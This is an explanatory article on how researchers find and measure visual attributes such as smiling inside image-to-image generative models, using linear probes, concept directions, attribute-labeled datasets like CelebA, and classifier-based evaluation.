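# Supervised concept probing and attribution in image-to-image generative models

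## Image-to-image models and what it means to find a concept inside one

An image-to-image model is a generative neural network that takes a picture as input and returns another picture. Some color old photographs or sharpen blurred ones, some turn a street map into an aerial view, and the newer ones follow typed instructions such as "make her smile". They all learn from examples rather than from hand-written rules, and no part of the trained network is labeled "smile", so a researcher who wants to know how the model handles smiles has to search for them among the numbers it computes between input and output.

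One way to search for a concept is supervised concept probing, which uses pictures labeled for an attribute, meaning a visual property that people can name (smiling, red, Gothic), and tests which of the model's internal numbers vary with the label. Attribution works backward from the output, scoring each region of the input picture, or each part of the network, by how much it contributed. Other researchers use "attribution" to mean tracing an output back to training pictures, as Park, Lai and colleagues do in *Concept-TRAK* (2025) for single concepts such as a cartoon character.

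Researchers developed many of these methods on generators that start from random noise or text and take no input image. Results from those generators may not hold for an image-editing model, so it matters which kind of model an experiment used.

### How a picture becomes a picture

Dong, Loy and colleagues (2015), in *Image Super-Resolution Using Deep Convolutional Networks*, built a restoration network small enough to describe completely. Ordinary interpolation first enlarges a low-resolution picture to the target size. The picture then passes through three layers of computation, each feeding its results to the next. The first layer has 64 filters. At every position, each filter multiplies a 9-by-9 patch of pixels by its weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero, producing one map per filter. The second layer condenses the 64 numbers at each position into 32, and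 the third combines 5-by-5 patches of those 32 maps into the pixels of the output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the output and the true sharp picture.

A unit is one of those filters together with its map, and the numbers in the map are the unit's activations. If a filter's weights match vertical edges, the unit's activations will be high along a door frame and near zero on the blank wall beside it.

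Each output pixel depends only on a 13-by-13 square of the input, so attribution to input regions is easy in the sense that nothing outside the square can matter. A smile in a large portrait is far too wide for any unit in this network to respond to as a whole. The input alone doesn't determine the sharp picture because, as Dong and colleagues point out, many sharp pictures shrink to the same blurred one, so the trained weights have to supply the missing detail. If the mouth is a four-pixel smear in the input but is smiling in the output, part of that smile came from the network.

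When an input is ambiguous, a model minimizes squared error by outputting the average of all plausible answers, which is a blur. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Their system, pix2pix, trains two networks against each other on paired pictures, such as a labeled diagram of a building's facade and a photograph of the same facade. The generator turns the diagram into a photograph. The discriminator receives the diagram together with a photograph and scores whether the photograph is real, and the generator is trained to raise that score for its outputs. A second loss term, with a weight of 100, keeps the output close to the true photograph pixel by pixel. Their facade set had 400 pictures, and training took under two hours on one graphics card.

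The discriminator needs the input picture too. When Isola and colleagues withheld it, the generator produced nearly the same output whatever the input. On street scenes, they ran an off-the-shelf recognition network over the generated photographs and measured the share of pixels it classified correctly. That share was 22% when the discriminator did not see the input, 57% when it did, and 66% when they also added the pixel-by-pixel term. Real photographs scored 80%.

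The pix2pix generator is a U-Net, an architecture common in the probing literature. Its first half repeatedly shrinks the picture down to a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and its second half expands the result back to full size. Skip connections copy the activations of each layer in the first half to the matching layer in the second. Isola and colleagues added them because input and output often share details, such as the position of edges, that can be lost in the bottleneck. These connections complicate the search for concepts because information can get from input to output without passing through the bottleneck.

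Paired pictures often don't exist. No photographer has the same horse standing in the same field as a zebra. CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) presented in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, works from two separate collections instead, say horses $X$ and zebras $Y$. One generator, $G$, turns horses into zebras, another, $F$, turns zebras into horses, and each collection has its own discriminator. Adversarial training alone leaves too much open, because $G$ could turn each horse photograph into an arbitrary zebra photograph and still produce a convincing collection. So Zhu and colleagues added a cycle loss:

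$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1$$

A photograph of a horse that is translated into a zebra and back should match the original. This only tests whether the original can be recovered, so a generator can satisfy it by encoding faint traces of the input in the zebra image.

### Editing by inversion

Training a diffusion model mixes noise into pictures, $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n$, and fits a network (for years usually a U-Net) to predict the noise $n$ from the noisy picture $x_t$. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise $x_T$ and removes a little at a time, so it needs an additional method to take an image as input. SDEdit, an early method for real photographs, adds random noise up to some point and then denoises toward a text prompt, as *DIA* (2025) recounts. Inversion removes the randomness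 by using DDIM, a deterministic version of the sampler. Each starting noise then leads to exactly one picture, so the steps can also run in reverse, from a photograph to the noise that should regenerate it.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the edit as running the photograph backward to its noise $x_T$, then denoising from the same $x_T$ while altering the activations $h_t$ at the U-Net's bottleneck. If the alteration is a good one, the result shows the same person, now smiling. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) introduced the technique in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* and named these bottleneck activations h-space. They tested the technique on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and faces from artworks.

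*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) examines a face model in which a picture is 3 × 256 × 256 numbers (about 197,000) and the bottleneck is 512 × 8 × 8 (about 33,000). The model computes a new set of bottleneck numbers at every step.

Inversion is less exact in practice than in theory. Text-driven models use guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt, and *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that guidance also magnifies small reconstruction errors until the regenerated picture drifts away from the original. A common fix, null-text inversion, tunes the model's stand-in for an empty prompt so that regeneration stays near the path of the inversion. For probing, the fair comparison for an edited picture is therefore the unedited reconstruction, because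 some of the difference from the original photograph may be inversion error.

A latent space is the set of codes from which a generator makes pictures. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) notes that in many GANs a code is a list of around 512 numbers. Each code determines one picture. Diffusion models have no single equivalent. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists several candidates, including the encoded text prompt, the compressed picture that many models denoise (64 × 64 × 4 numbers for a 256 × 256 picture, in one example), and the internal state at each step. When a paper reports a smile "in the latent space" of a diffusion model, the phrase could refer to any of these, so it helps to check which one is meant.

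### Editors that process everything together

Current editors such as Black Forest Labs's FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-Edit replace the U-Net with a transformer, a network that operates on sequences of tokens. Each token is a list of numbers representing one piece of text or one patch of a picture. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of FLUX.2's predecessor. An autoencoder compresses the reference image (the picture to edit or draw from) into tokens. The model appends these to the noisy tokens that will become the output, with a position code that distinguishes the two pictures, and processes them together with the instruction's tokens. After the last layer, it discards the text tokens and decodes the output tokens into a picture. Stacking the reference onto the output as extra channels worked worse in the paper's early experiments.

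Tokens exchange information through attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a weight for every token in the sequence and mixes their contents in proportion to those weights. In a test from *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026), the reference image is a plain green square and the instruction asks FLUX.2 to draw a chair "in this color". The instruction doesn't include the word "green", so the color has to reach the output tokens through attention, either directly from the reference tokens or through the text tokens.

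Qwen-Image-Edit receives the reference image in two forms. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), a vision-language model encodes the image along with the instruction for the text stream, and a separate autoencoder supplies a more literal version to the image stream. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor that also pairs a vision-language encoder with an autoencoder and handles generation and editing in one model. As Ge and colleagues observe, an experiment can test when FLUX.2's text tokens pick up the reference's content, but in Qwen-Image-Edit they contain it from the start.

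These transformers have no U-Net bottleneck, and so no h-space. Recent papers still work with h-space. *FLUID* (2025) uses it to disguise the identity of real faces, *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models* (2025) to remove haze from photographs, and *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) to transfer artists' styles. Researchers would have to test any findings from these studies about the bottleneck again in an editor like FLUX.2.

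### Readable, located, used

The claim that "smiling" is inside one of these models could mean that the attribute is readable from a layer, that it is located in particular features of the layer, or that the model uses those features to put a smile in the output. Each of these needs different evidence, and it's easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

Readability is the weakest sense of finding a concept. Researchers test it by running labeled portraits through the model, recording one layer's activations, and training a probe (a small classifier, often a linear one) to predict from them whether the person is smiling. The probe then has to do well on portraits it wasn't trained on. In an image-to-image model, a high score is less impressive than it sounds because the smile was already in the input. A network that merely copied its input would keep the smile as readable in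 every layer as it is in the pixels. The score therefore has to exceed a baseline, such as the score of the same probe trained on the raw pixels or on a copy of the network with random weights. A low score isn't conclusive either, since the layer may hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

The opposite problem is that a powerful probe may learn the task itself. In *StitchEdit*, Guo and Xu (2026) used Qwen-Image-Edit to produce depth maps, which record each point's distance from the camera. They froze the model's 60 blocks and trained small add-on weights for 50,000 steps on 3 million picture-depth pairs. They took the success as confirmation that the model already encodes rich geometry. It may, but with that much training, some of the skill could be in the add-on weights.

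Their results also give a good example of information that a model has but underuses. On edits that depend on 3D structure, the depth in Qwen-Image-Edit's own output correlated with the target depth at 0.71. After Guo and Xu fine-tuned the depth add-on for editing, the figure was 0.92. If the geometry was in there all along, the original editor was not making the most of it. (What they call gradient probing is a different thing again. It compares two training objectives layer by layer and does not test for an attribute.)

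To say that smiling is located somewhere, a researcher has to compare features with one another. For single units, one way is the method of GAN Dissection, which Zhou (2021) summarizes in *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation*: mark where an object appears in the output, then look for units whose activation maps cover the same area. A smile unit would be active over smiling mouths and quiet over other mouths. The alternative is a concept direction, a combination of many units along which the attribute grows or shrinks. Haas and colleagues computed one for smiling. Their model generates faces from noise, with no input picture. They generated many faces, had a classifier score each one, picked the faces with the highest and lowest smile scores, and averaged the differences between their bottleneck activations:

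$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

In h-space, the direction stabilized after a few labeled examples. The same method applied to the starting noise $x_T$ needed more than 200 for a similar result, which is decent evidence that the bottleneck is the better place to look for a smile. But the bottleneck doesn't capture everything in an image. When Haas and colleagues swapped all the bottleneck activations between two faces, high-level properties such as gender swapped too, but the backgrounds did not change.

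If smiling faces in the sample are also more often female, a smile direction found by averaging picks up some of that difference too. To measure this, Haas and colleagues edited ten batches of 100 generated faces and scored the results with CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture fits a phrase. Moving along the smile direction shifted the smile score by 0.26, the glasses score by 0.29 and the gender score by 0.31. By this measure, the direction changed gender more than it changed the smile. CLIP scores for different phrases may not be on quite the same scale, but it's hard to say that this direction isolates smiling. Haas and colleagues then removed its overlap with the other attributes by subtracting its projection onto their directions. This reduced the gender shift to 0.09 and kept the smile shift at 0.24, but the glasses shift only fell to 0.20.

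To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations during a run and seeing how the output changes. Haas and colleagues replaced $h$ with $h + \gamma v$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength, and smiles appeared. This shows that the layers after the bottleneck turn the direction $v$ into a smile. It doesn't show whether the model relies on $v$ when it regenerates a photograph of someone who was already smiling, because that smile could come mostly through the skip connections or from the starting noise.

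A better test for an image-to-image model would start from a smiling input and remove the direction. If the person stops smiling, the rest of the picture stays the same, and removing a random direction of equal size has little effect, then the model was using the direction. In an editing model, the instruction must also not mention smiling. Ge and colleagues left every property they studied out of the instruction, so any that appeared in the output must have come from the reference image. They also state that decoding what the text tokens contain, "like a linear probe", doesn't show that the model uses it, so they also blocked attention between tokens and copied activations from one run to another.

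### What "supervised" means here

In supervised concept probing, "supervised" describes the search for concepts, not how the model was trained. Computer vision researchers also use the word for training, and call pix2pix supervised because it learns from paired pictures. Haas and colleagues studied a face generator trained without attribute labels, but their smile direction is a supervised result because they chose "smiling" in advance and sorted pictures by it.

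Zhou describes a typical supervised procedure, HiGAN, for a GAN that generates scenes from noise. HiGAN samples thousands of latent codes and generates a picture from each. Ready-made classifiers then label each picture for about a hundred attributes, such as the lighting of a room. For each attribute, HiGAN fits a linear boundary in the latent space between codes whose pictures have the attribute and codes whose pictures lack it. It then moves codes across the boundary, generates new pictures, and measures how much the classifier's score rises. It keeps the boundaries where the score rises most. This last step is needed to show that moving the code changes the picture, because fitting a boundary shows only that the attribute can be read from the code.

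The labels in HiGAN come from classifiers, as in the smile experiment. This takes little effort, but "smiling" then means whatever the classifier scores as smiling, including its mistakes. Text can also replace labels. Kwon and colleagues found their directions by describing the desired change in a prompt and using CLIP to steer toward it.

Unsupervised discovery instead looks for the directions along which activations vary most, or that change the output most, and a person works out afterward what each one does. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, usually start without labels too. Such methods can find concepts nobody thought to label, while a supervised search over the 40 attributes in the CelebA face collection can find only those 40. Haas and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which extracts the directions of greatest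 variation, on the bottleneck of their face model and identified several of them as pose, gender, age and smile. They report that directions from models of churches and bedrooms, where the pictures don't line up the way cropped faces do, were harder to interpret.

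## Picture sets of a single category and how they are labeled

Most probing studies use a single-category set, which contains pictures of one kind of thing, labeled for attributes that vary within that kind. The same few sets recur: CelebA, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ for human faces, AFHQ-Dog for dogs and LSUN-Church for churches. The faces line up from picture to picture because the makers of the sets cropped them that way.

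Aligning the faces helps when researchers average over many of them to get a concept direction, as Haas and colleagues did at a bottleneck of 8 × 8 positions. If every mouth falls in the same few positions, the smile direction should be concentrated there rather than spread across the grid, as it would be if mouths could be anywhere. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) uses FFHQ as its example of data with a regular structure, in which hair and background are the most irregular parts.

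Pictures of a single category also share parts, so the same attributes can be labeled in all of them. Every face has a mouth, for example, so every picture of a face can be labeled as smiling or not smiling. In a mixed collection of faces, buses and kitchens, most pictures without a smile would have no face, and a probe could score well just by detecting faces. Using one category removes that shortcut, but correlations between attributes within the category remain.

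Single-category sets are also practical because many of the available generators make only one kind of picture. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) matched sparse autoencoder features to named concepts in diffusion models that generate from noise and take in photographs by inversion. It used separate pretrained models for faces, churches and dogs. A church model can't generate a smile, so probing it requires pictures of churches.

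### The main sets

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph comes with the positions of five facial landmarks and 40 yes-or-no labels, such as Smiling, Bald and Wearing Hat.

CelebA-HQ is a sharper selection of the CelebA photographs. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) describes a process that removes compression artifacts, enlarges each picture fourfold with a super-resolution network, rotates and crops it using the eye and mouth landmarks, and keeps the best 30,000 at 1024 × 1024 pixels. The 40 CelebA labels still apply. The super-resolution network was trained adversarially, and it generated some of the fine detail in the pictures. An attribution study that traces skin texture back to a CelebA-HQ input may therefore be tracing it to another generative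 model.

FFHQ has 70,000 faces at the same resolution as CelebA-HQ, but it has no labels like CelebA's 40. According to *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), FFHQ's makers collected pictures from Flickr, aligned and cropped them automatically, and paid online workers to remove statues, paintings and photographs of photographs. The pictures vary more in age, ethnicity and background than those in CelebA-HQ, and include more glasses and hats.

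AFHQ has about 5,000 pictures each of cat, dog and wildlife faces, according to *StarGAN v2* (2019). They are 512 × 512 pixels, with the eyes at the center, and poor-quality pictures were removed by hand. *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022) reports 4,739 training and 500 validation pictures in the dog part, and describes their style as far more consistent than in Stanford Dogs.

LSUN-Church, a set of outdoor photographs of churches, is much less uniform. Churches have no landmark comparable to the eyes in a face for aligning the pictures, so He and colleagues resize each photograph and keep the central square. A steeple may be on the left, on the right or out of frame. They also point out that neither LSUN-Church nor AFHQ-Dog has reliable attribute labels for individual pictures, so labels such as "Gothic" and "sleepy" must come from another source.

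### Where labels come from

People labeled the images in CelebA, but the process is poorly documented. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) found only a statement that "a professional labeling company" had done the work, with no description of the method or estimate of accuracy. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) describes a later extension, CelebA-Dialog, which grades five attributes from 0 to 5, so a faint smile can get an intermediate grade instead of a yes or no.

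Generated pictures come without labels, so researchers usually label them with a trained classifier, as in HiGAN. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* trained 40 classifiers on CelebA-HQ, one per attribute. It used each one to label 200,000 generated faces, then discarded the half on which the classifier was least confident. The results therefore describe clear cases and provide little information about ambiguous ones, such as faint smiles. *TunaGAN* (2019) instead used a commercial Microsoft service to label 20,307 generated faces for 27 features, including age, smile and facial hair.

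Matching units to objects by area, as in GAN Dissection, requires a label for every pixel, which a segmentation network can supply. *FurryGAN* (2022) presents a GAN that generates faces from noise and separates them from the background. Generated pictures have no true outlines to compare against, so the paper uses outlines drawn by a segmentation network called TRACER as ground truth. TRACER captures hair and whiskers, which the networks in earlier studies missed. If one of those networks had supplied the labels, a unit that responds to whiskers would have seemed to respond to the background.

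Like Kwon and colleagues, He and colleagues used text in place of labels. For "Gothic", they gave CLIP the phrases "Church" and "Gothic Church". Their target phrase for "wooden" was "Wooden House", so that direction may also add features of a house. They then scored the edited images of churches and dogs partly by CLIP similarity to the target description. Because they used CLIP both to set the target and to score the result, an edit that raised the CLIP score would count as a success even if it didn't look Gothic to a person.

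The newest option is to ask a vision-language model, which can answer a question such as "is this person smiling?" about any picture. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, point out that such labels are noisy and that the process cannot correct its own errors, so they have people correct discrepancies.

### Errors in CelebA

Wu and colleagues had two annotators independently label 1,000 CelebA pictures for all 40 attributes. The annotators agreed on at least 95% of the pictures for only 12 attributes. They disagreed on 3 pictures for eyeglasses, 206 for big lips and 512 for high cheekbones, the last of which is no better than chance. For smiling, the standard example in this literature, they disagreed on 141.

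The set also contains duplicates, often the same photograph from different websites, which should have identical labels. Among 5,068 duplicate pairs, Wu and colleagues found contradictory labels for every attribute, from 10 pairs for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose, with 196 for smiling.

For the 12 attributes that people can label consistently, Wu and colleagues then checked CelebA's labels against a consensus of two people. Error rates differed sharply between positive and negative labels. Of the faces labeled bald, 43% were not bald, while under 1% of the faces labeled not bald were wrong. The positive labels were wrong 57% of the time for goatees and 56% of the time for necklaces. The necklace errors may be due to the original annotators seeing the full photograph while the checkers saw only the cropped face. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022)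 estimates that at least a third of the pictures have one or more wrong labels.

Classifiers can learn to reproduce such errors, as the label Mouth Slightly Open illustrates. Wu and colleagues found that about 21% of the "closed" labels and 2% of the "open" ones were wrong, or roughly 12% of all labels. Classifiers trained on these labels still agreed with them 94% of the time on new pictures. If the errors had been random, even a classifier that judged every mouth correctly would have agreed only about 88% of the time, so the classifiers must have learned to predict some of the mistakes. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports that the mistakes correlate with smiling, blur and high cheekbones, which makes them partly predictable.

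When Wu and colleagues tested the same classifiers against corrected labels, accuracy fell to about 85%. Classifiers trained and tested on corrected labels reached 95%. The researchers also averaged heat maps of the regions that influenced one classifier's decision, which works because CelebA's faces are aligned. The map for corrected labels centered on the mouth, while the map for the original labels had no clear focus there. A probe trained and tested on CelebA's labels could likewise score very well on held-out pictures while detecting something slightly different from the named attribute.

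### Rare attributes and missed positives

Classifiers trained on CelebA add errors of their own, and the usual accuracy figure can hide them. He and colleagues trained four classifiers on CelebA to measure the effects of their edits. Their main results use ResNet-18, but the figures below are for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer whose weaknesses are easier to see.

Recall is the share of labeled positives that a classifier finds, and specificity is the share of labeled negatives that it correctly leaves alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

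$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

The share of positive faces, the score for always answering "no" and the last column follow from the published figures by arithmetic.

| Attribute | Positive faces | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Measured size of a 100-point change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 48% | 90.9% | 51.7% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 82 points |
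| Bald | 2% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 48.4% | 73.9% | 48 points |
| Big Lips | 15% | 78.1% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 60.9% | 22 points |

Bald has the highest accuracy of the three labels, 98.4%, because so few faces have the label. Out of 10,000 faces, only about 207 are labeled bald, and the classifier finds 100 of them, misses 107 and wrongly flags 56 others. Answering "no" every time would score 97.9% for Bald, and for Big Lips it would beat the classifier. Balanced accuracy makes this problem visible because a constant answer always scores 50%.

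Balanced accuracy can also mislead. A classifier that finds 90% of the bald faces and wrongly flags 10% of the others would have a balanced accuracy of 90%, but only about one in six of the faces it flags would be bald.

Missed positives matter most when a researcher uses the classifier to measure an edit. Suppose an intervention really does give every face in a sample big lips, where none had them before. The classifier would have flagged 14% of the faces before the edit (its false alarms) and would flag 36% afterward, so a complete change would register as 22 points. In general,

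$$\text{measured change} = (2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1) \times \text{true change}$$

provided that the classifier makes errors on edited pictures at the same rate as on photographs, which nobody can take for granted. The same shrinkage applies to side effects. If an "older" edit also makes people bald, about half of that will go unrecorded, and the edit will look cleaner than it is.

Some of the transformer's misses may be correct answers, since Wu and colleagues judged 43% of the "bald" faces in CelebA not to be bald. The captions of both classifier tables in *CASL* name the CelebA test set, but the transformer's figures imply that 15% of the faces have big lips and ResNet-18's imply 33%. The two tables can't describe the same labeled pictures, so it's unwise to compare the classifiers closely on that attribute.

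The choice of classifier can change which editing method scores best. He and colleagues score each edit by dividing the average change in the target attribute by the average change in all the others. They use raw classifier scores instead of yes-or-no answers, so the formula above doesn't carry over exactly. For smiling, their method scores 4.5 with ResNet-18 and SwiftEdit, a rival method, scores 3.4. On the same edited pictures, SwiftEdit scores higher with the other three classifiers, by 4.5 to 3.2 on MobileNetV2, by 4.7 to 3.6 on VGG16 and narrowly on the transformer. He and colleagues advise treating the ratio as a relative measure within one classifier, but the ranking of the methods still depends on which classifier is used.

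### Pictures made to order

One way to avoid bad labels is to make pictures whose attributes are known in advance. 3D Shapes is a set of computer renderings of a simple object in a room. The program that draws each picture sets the object's shape, color and size, the colors of the wall and floor, and the viewing angle, so every label is correct.

*Evaluation of Correctness in Unsupervised Many-to-Many Image Translation* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2021) uses 3D Shapes to test image-to-image GANs that take two pictures, an input and a guidance image. It divides the dataset into two collections. In one, the wall and floor colors vary while size and angle stay fixed. In the other, size and angle vary while the wall and floor colors stay fixed. The object's shape and color vary in both. A correct translation takes the object's shape and color from the input, and whatever varies only in the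 target collection from the guidance image.

The MUNIT model copied the wall and floor colors from the guidance image 100% of the time and kept the input's shape 96% of the time. But when the objects in the two images differed in color, it kept the input's color less than 1% of the time. Bashkirova and colleagues attribute this tendency to replace all color to MUNIT's architecture, which applies the guidance image by rescaling whole activation maps equally at every position. This method suits colors and textures better than local features.

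A similar test on CelebA used black-haired men in one collection and smiling young women in the other. StarGAN v2 transferred blond hair correctly 83% of the time, but beards only 28% and smiles 22%. This fits the same explanation, though the evidence is weaker because the attribute classifier was less accurate. The CelebA classifier averaged 92%, which can hide lower accuracy on some attributes, while the classifiers for 3D Shapes were nearly perfect, apart from a slightly less accurate one for viewing angle.

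*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* points out that rendered sets contain every combination of attributes equally often. Real collections have gaps, such as very few long-haired men, and those gaps are one source of entanglement. A method that separates attributes well on 3D Shapes may therefore not have been tested on the harder task of separating them when some combinations are rare.

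Another approach is to generate the examples with a text-to-image model. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated pictures can replace collected ones. They took 41 concepts, such as striped, steeple and cast iron, with 50 to 120 real pictures each, and generated 200 pictures per concept with each of three models (Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1). They probed image classifiers, not generators. For each concept, they computed one direction from the real pictures and one from the generated pictures, by comparing average activations with those for unrelated pictures.

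The cosine similarity between the two directions, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, averaged 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion, but it varied widely by concept. Steeple scored high with all three generators (0.73 to 0.84), and cast iron scored low (0.16 to 0.31). Cloister scored 0.89 with Stable Diffusion but only 0.39 with GPT-Image-1, so a generator that works for one church concept may fail for another.

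Generated pictures of a concept also resemble one another too much. The average CLIP similarity within a concept was 0.74 for real pictures and between 0.86 and 0.91 for generated ones. A direction computed from generated pictures will therefore look stable from one sample to the next, but part of that stability comes from the lack of variety in the pictures.

Astolfi and colleagues next measured how much each concept contributed to a classifier's decision, for example how much "steeple" contributed to "church". Switching from real to generated pictures changed this importance score by about 0.04 on average. This error is more than half the average score for real pictures, which is about 0.07 in their per-concept tables.

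The same experiment included a third kind of designed data, pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. Astolfi and colleagues had GPT-Image-1 remove a concept from a photograph, such as the grass in a picture of a golf ball, and leave everything else unchanged. Removing a concept lowered its importance score by an average of 0.031 when the direction came from real pictures, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 when it came from generated ones.

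Such pairs are attractive for probing because identity, pose and background should cancel out when a researcher subtracts one picture's activations from the other's, provided the edit left them unchanged. Astolfi and colleagues compared the fall in each concept's importance with the fall in the classifier's confidence in the right answer, and found a rank correlation of 0.66. The edits evidently removed something that the classifiers relied on, but this correlation can't rule out that GPT-Image-1 changed the ball or the lighting along with the grass.

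## Reading an attribute from activations with a linear probe

A linear probe computes a score for one attribute as a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with one weight per unit. Researchers keep the probe this simple on purpose, because if a weighted sum is enough to separate smiling faces from unsmiling ones, the network must already have mostly separated them by that layer.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In the classifiers they studied, the classes became easier to separate with each deeper layer. They attributed this to training, because a classifier's last layer has to separate the classes. An image-to-image model's last layer has to produce pixels instead, so an attribute could be easiest to read at any layer. Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each layer to find the best one.

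### Fitting and testing a probe

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical procedure to probe Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They generated about 3,000 pictures from prompts that leave gender open, such as "a photo of a person", and recorded the activations of each attention layer at each denoising step. They then used a classifier to label the finished pictures, so each training example for a probe pairs activations from partway through the process with a label for the final picture.

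A single layer can produce 640 channels at 1,024 positions. Zaleska and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions, which left 640 numbers per picture and cut the storage for one layer from about 183 GB to 0.2 GB. This pooling discards location. If a channel's map is 0, 0 in the top row and 4, 2 in the bottom row, its average is 1.5, and swapping the rows would not change it. Pooling should also work badly for small attributes such as earrings, because a few active positions get averaged with about a thousand inactive ones.

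For a yes-or-no attribute, the probe is a logistic regression. It turns the pooled activations $h$ into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ has one weight per channel and $b$ is a constant. Training looks for the values that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if picture $i$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The first part penalizes confident wrong answers. The second part is regularization, which keeps the weights small. For a graded attribute such as age, a researcher would predict the number itself and replace the first part with squared error, which gives ridge regression.

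Suppose a layer has two channels, and training a probe for "smiling" gives $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. A portrait with pooled activations $(1.5, 0.5)$ scores $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$, so the probe gives it an 88% probability of smiling. A portrait with $(0.2, 0.9)$ scores $0.4 - 0.9 - 0.5 = -1$, which gives a probability of 27%.

Real layers have far more channels, with 1,280 at Stable Diffusion's bottleneck. With only 1,000 training pictures, a linear probe there can easily overfit, matching practically any set of labels, even random ones, so only its score on held-out pictures is very informative. Zaleska and colleagues also rescaled every channel to the same spread before fitting. Without that step, the penalty on large weights falls hardest on channels with small activations, which need large weights to have any effect.

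One of their side experiments shows how large the gap between training and test scores can be. They trained probes to distinguish pictures whose prompt requested an attribute from pictures where the model produced it unprompted. The probe for "an older person" scored 84% on its training data and 69% on new data. The probe for "a sad person" scored 74% on training data and 57% on new data, where guessing would score 50%.

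Zaleska and colleagues take the above-chance scores as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for requested and unrequested attributes. This claim seems stronger than the experiment supports, because a different prompt would change the activations somewhat anyway. But the result matters for anyone building a probe set, because if the pictures of men come from prompts that say "man", a probe may partly be detecting the prompt.

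### Keeping the positions

Instead of averaging over positions, a researcher can apply the same weights at each position and get a map of scores. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this method to find out whether a GAN's activations show which pixels are hair, nose or wall. Their GANs generate pictures from noise and take no input image. The probe combines all the layers before the last one:

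$$S = \sum_i \text{up}(T_i x_i)$$

The activations of layer $i$ are $x_i$, and the matrix $T_i$ has one row of weights per class. The function "up" enlarges each layer's result to the size of the output picture. Each pixel gets the class with the highest total across layers.

Ready-made segmentation networks supplied the labels, with 15 regions for faces. Xu and Zheng trained on 51,200 generated pictures and tested on 10,000 others. They scored each class by the area where prediction and label overlap, divided by the area that either one covers, and averaged over the classes. These are the percentages for StyleGAN2, the newest of their three GANs:

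| Pictures | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe, 16 labeled pictures | Linear probe, 1 labeled picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 79.7 | 81.0 | 70.2 | 55.6 |
| Bedrooms | 53.9 | 55.8 | 42.2 | 21.5 |
| Churches | 37.7 | 38.7 | 27.7 | 19.7 |

The activations produce the picture, so it's no surprise that they contain its layout, as Xu and Zheng say. A more powerful probe adds little. The nonlinear probe in the table puts each layer's activations through three convolutional layers and gains at most two points over the linear probe. Another nonlinear design did worse than the linear probe on bedrooms and churches in all three GANs. The linear probe fell furthest behind on bedrooms from the older StyleGAN, where it scored 39.9 and the best nonlinear probe scored 43.3.

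The nonlinear probe scores about as badly as the linear one on churches, and the classes and labeling network differ from those used for faces, so the low score for churches doesn't mean that the GAN represents them less linearly. The columns for small training sets are easier to compare, because each score can be measured against the full linear probe's score for the same category. A probe trained on one labeled picture reaches 70% of the full score for faces but only 52% for churches, probably because a single portrait shows most of the regions a face can have, while a single photograph of a church may be missing several classes.

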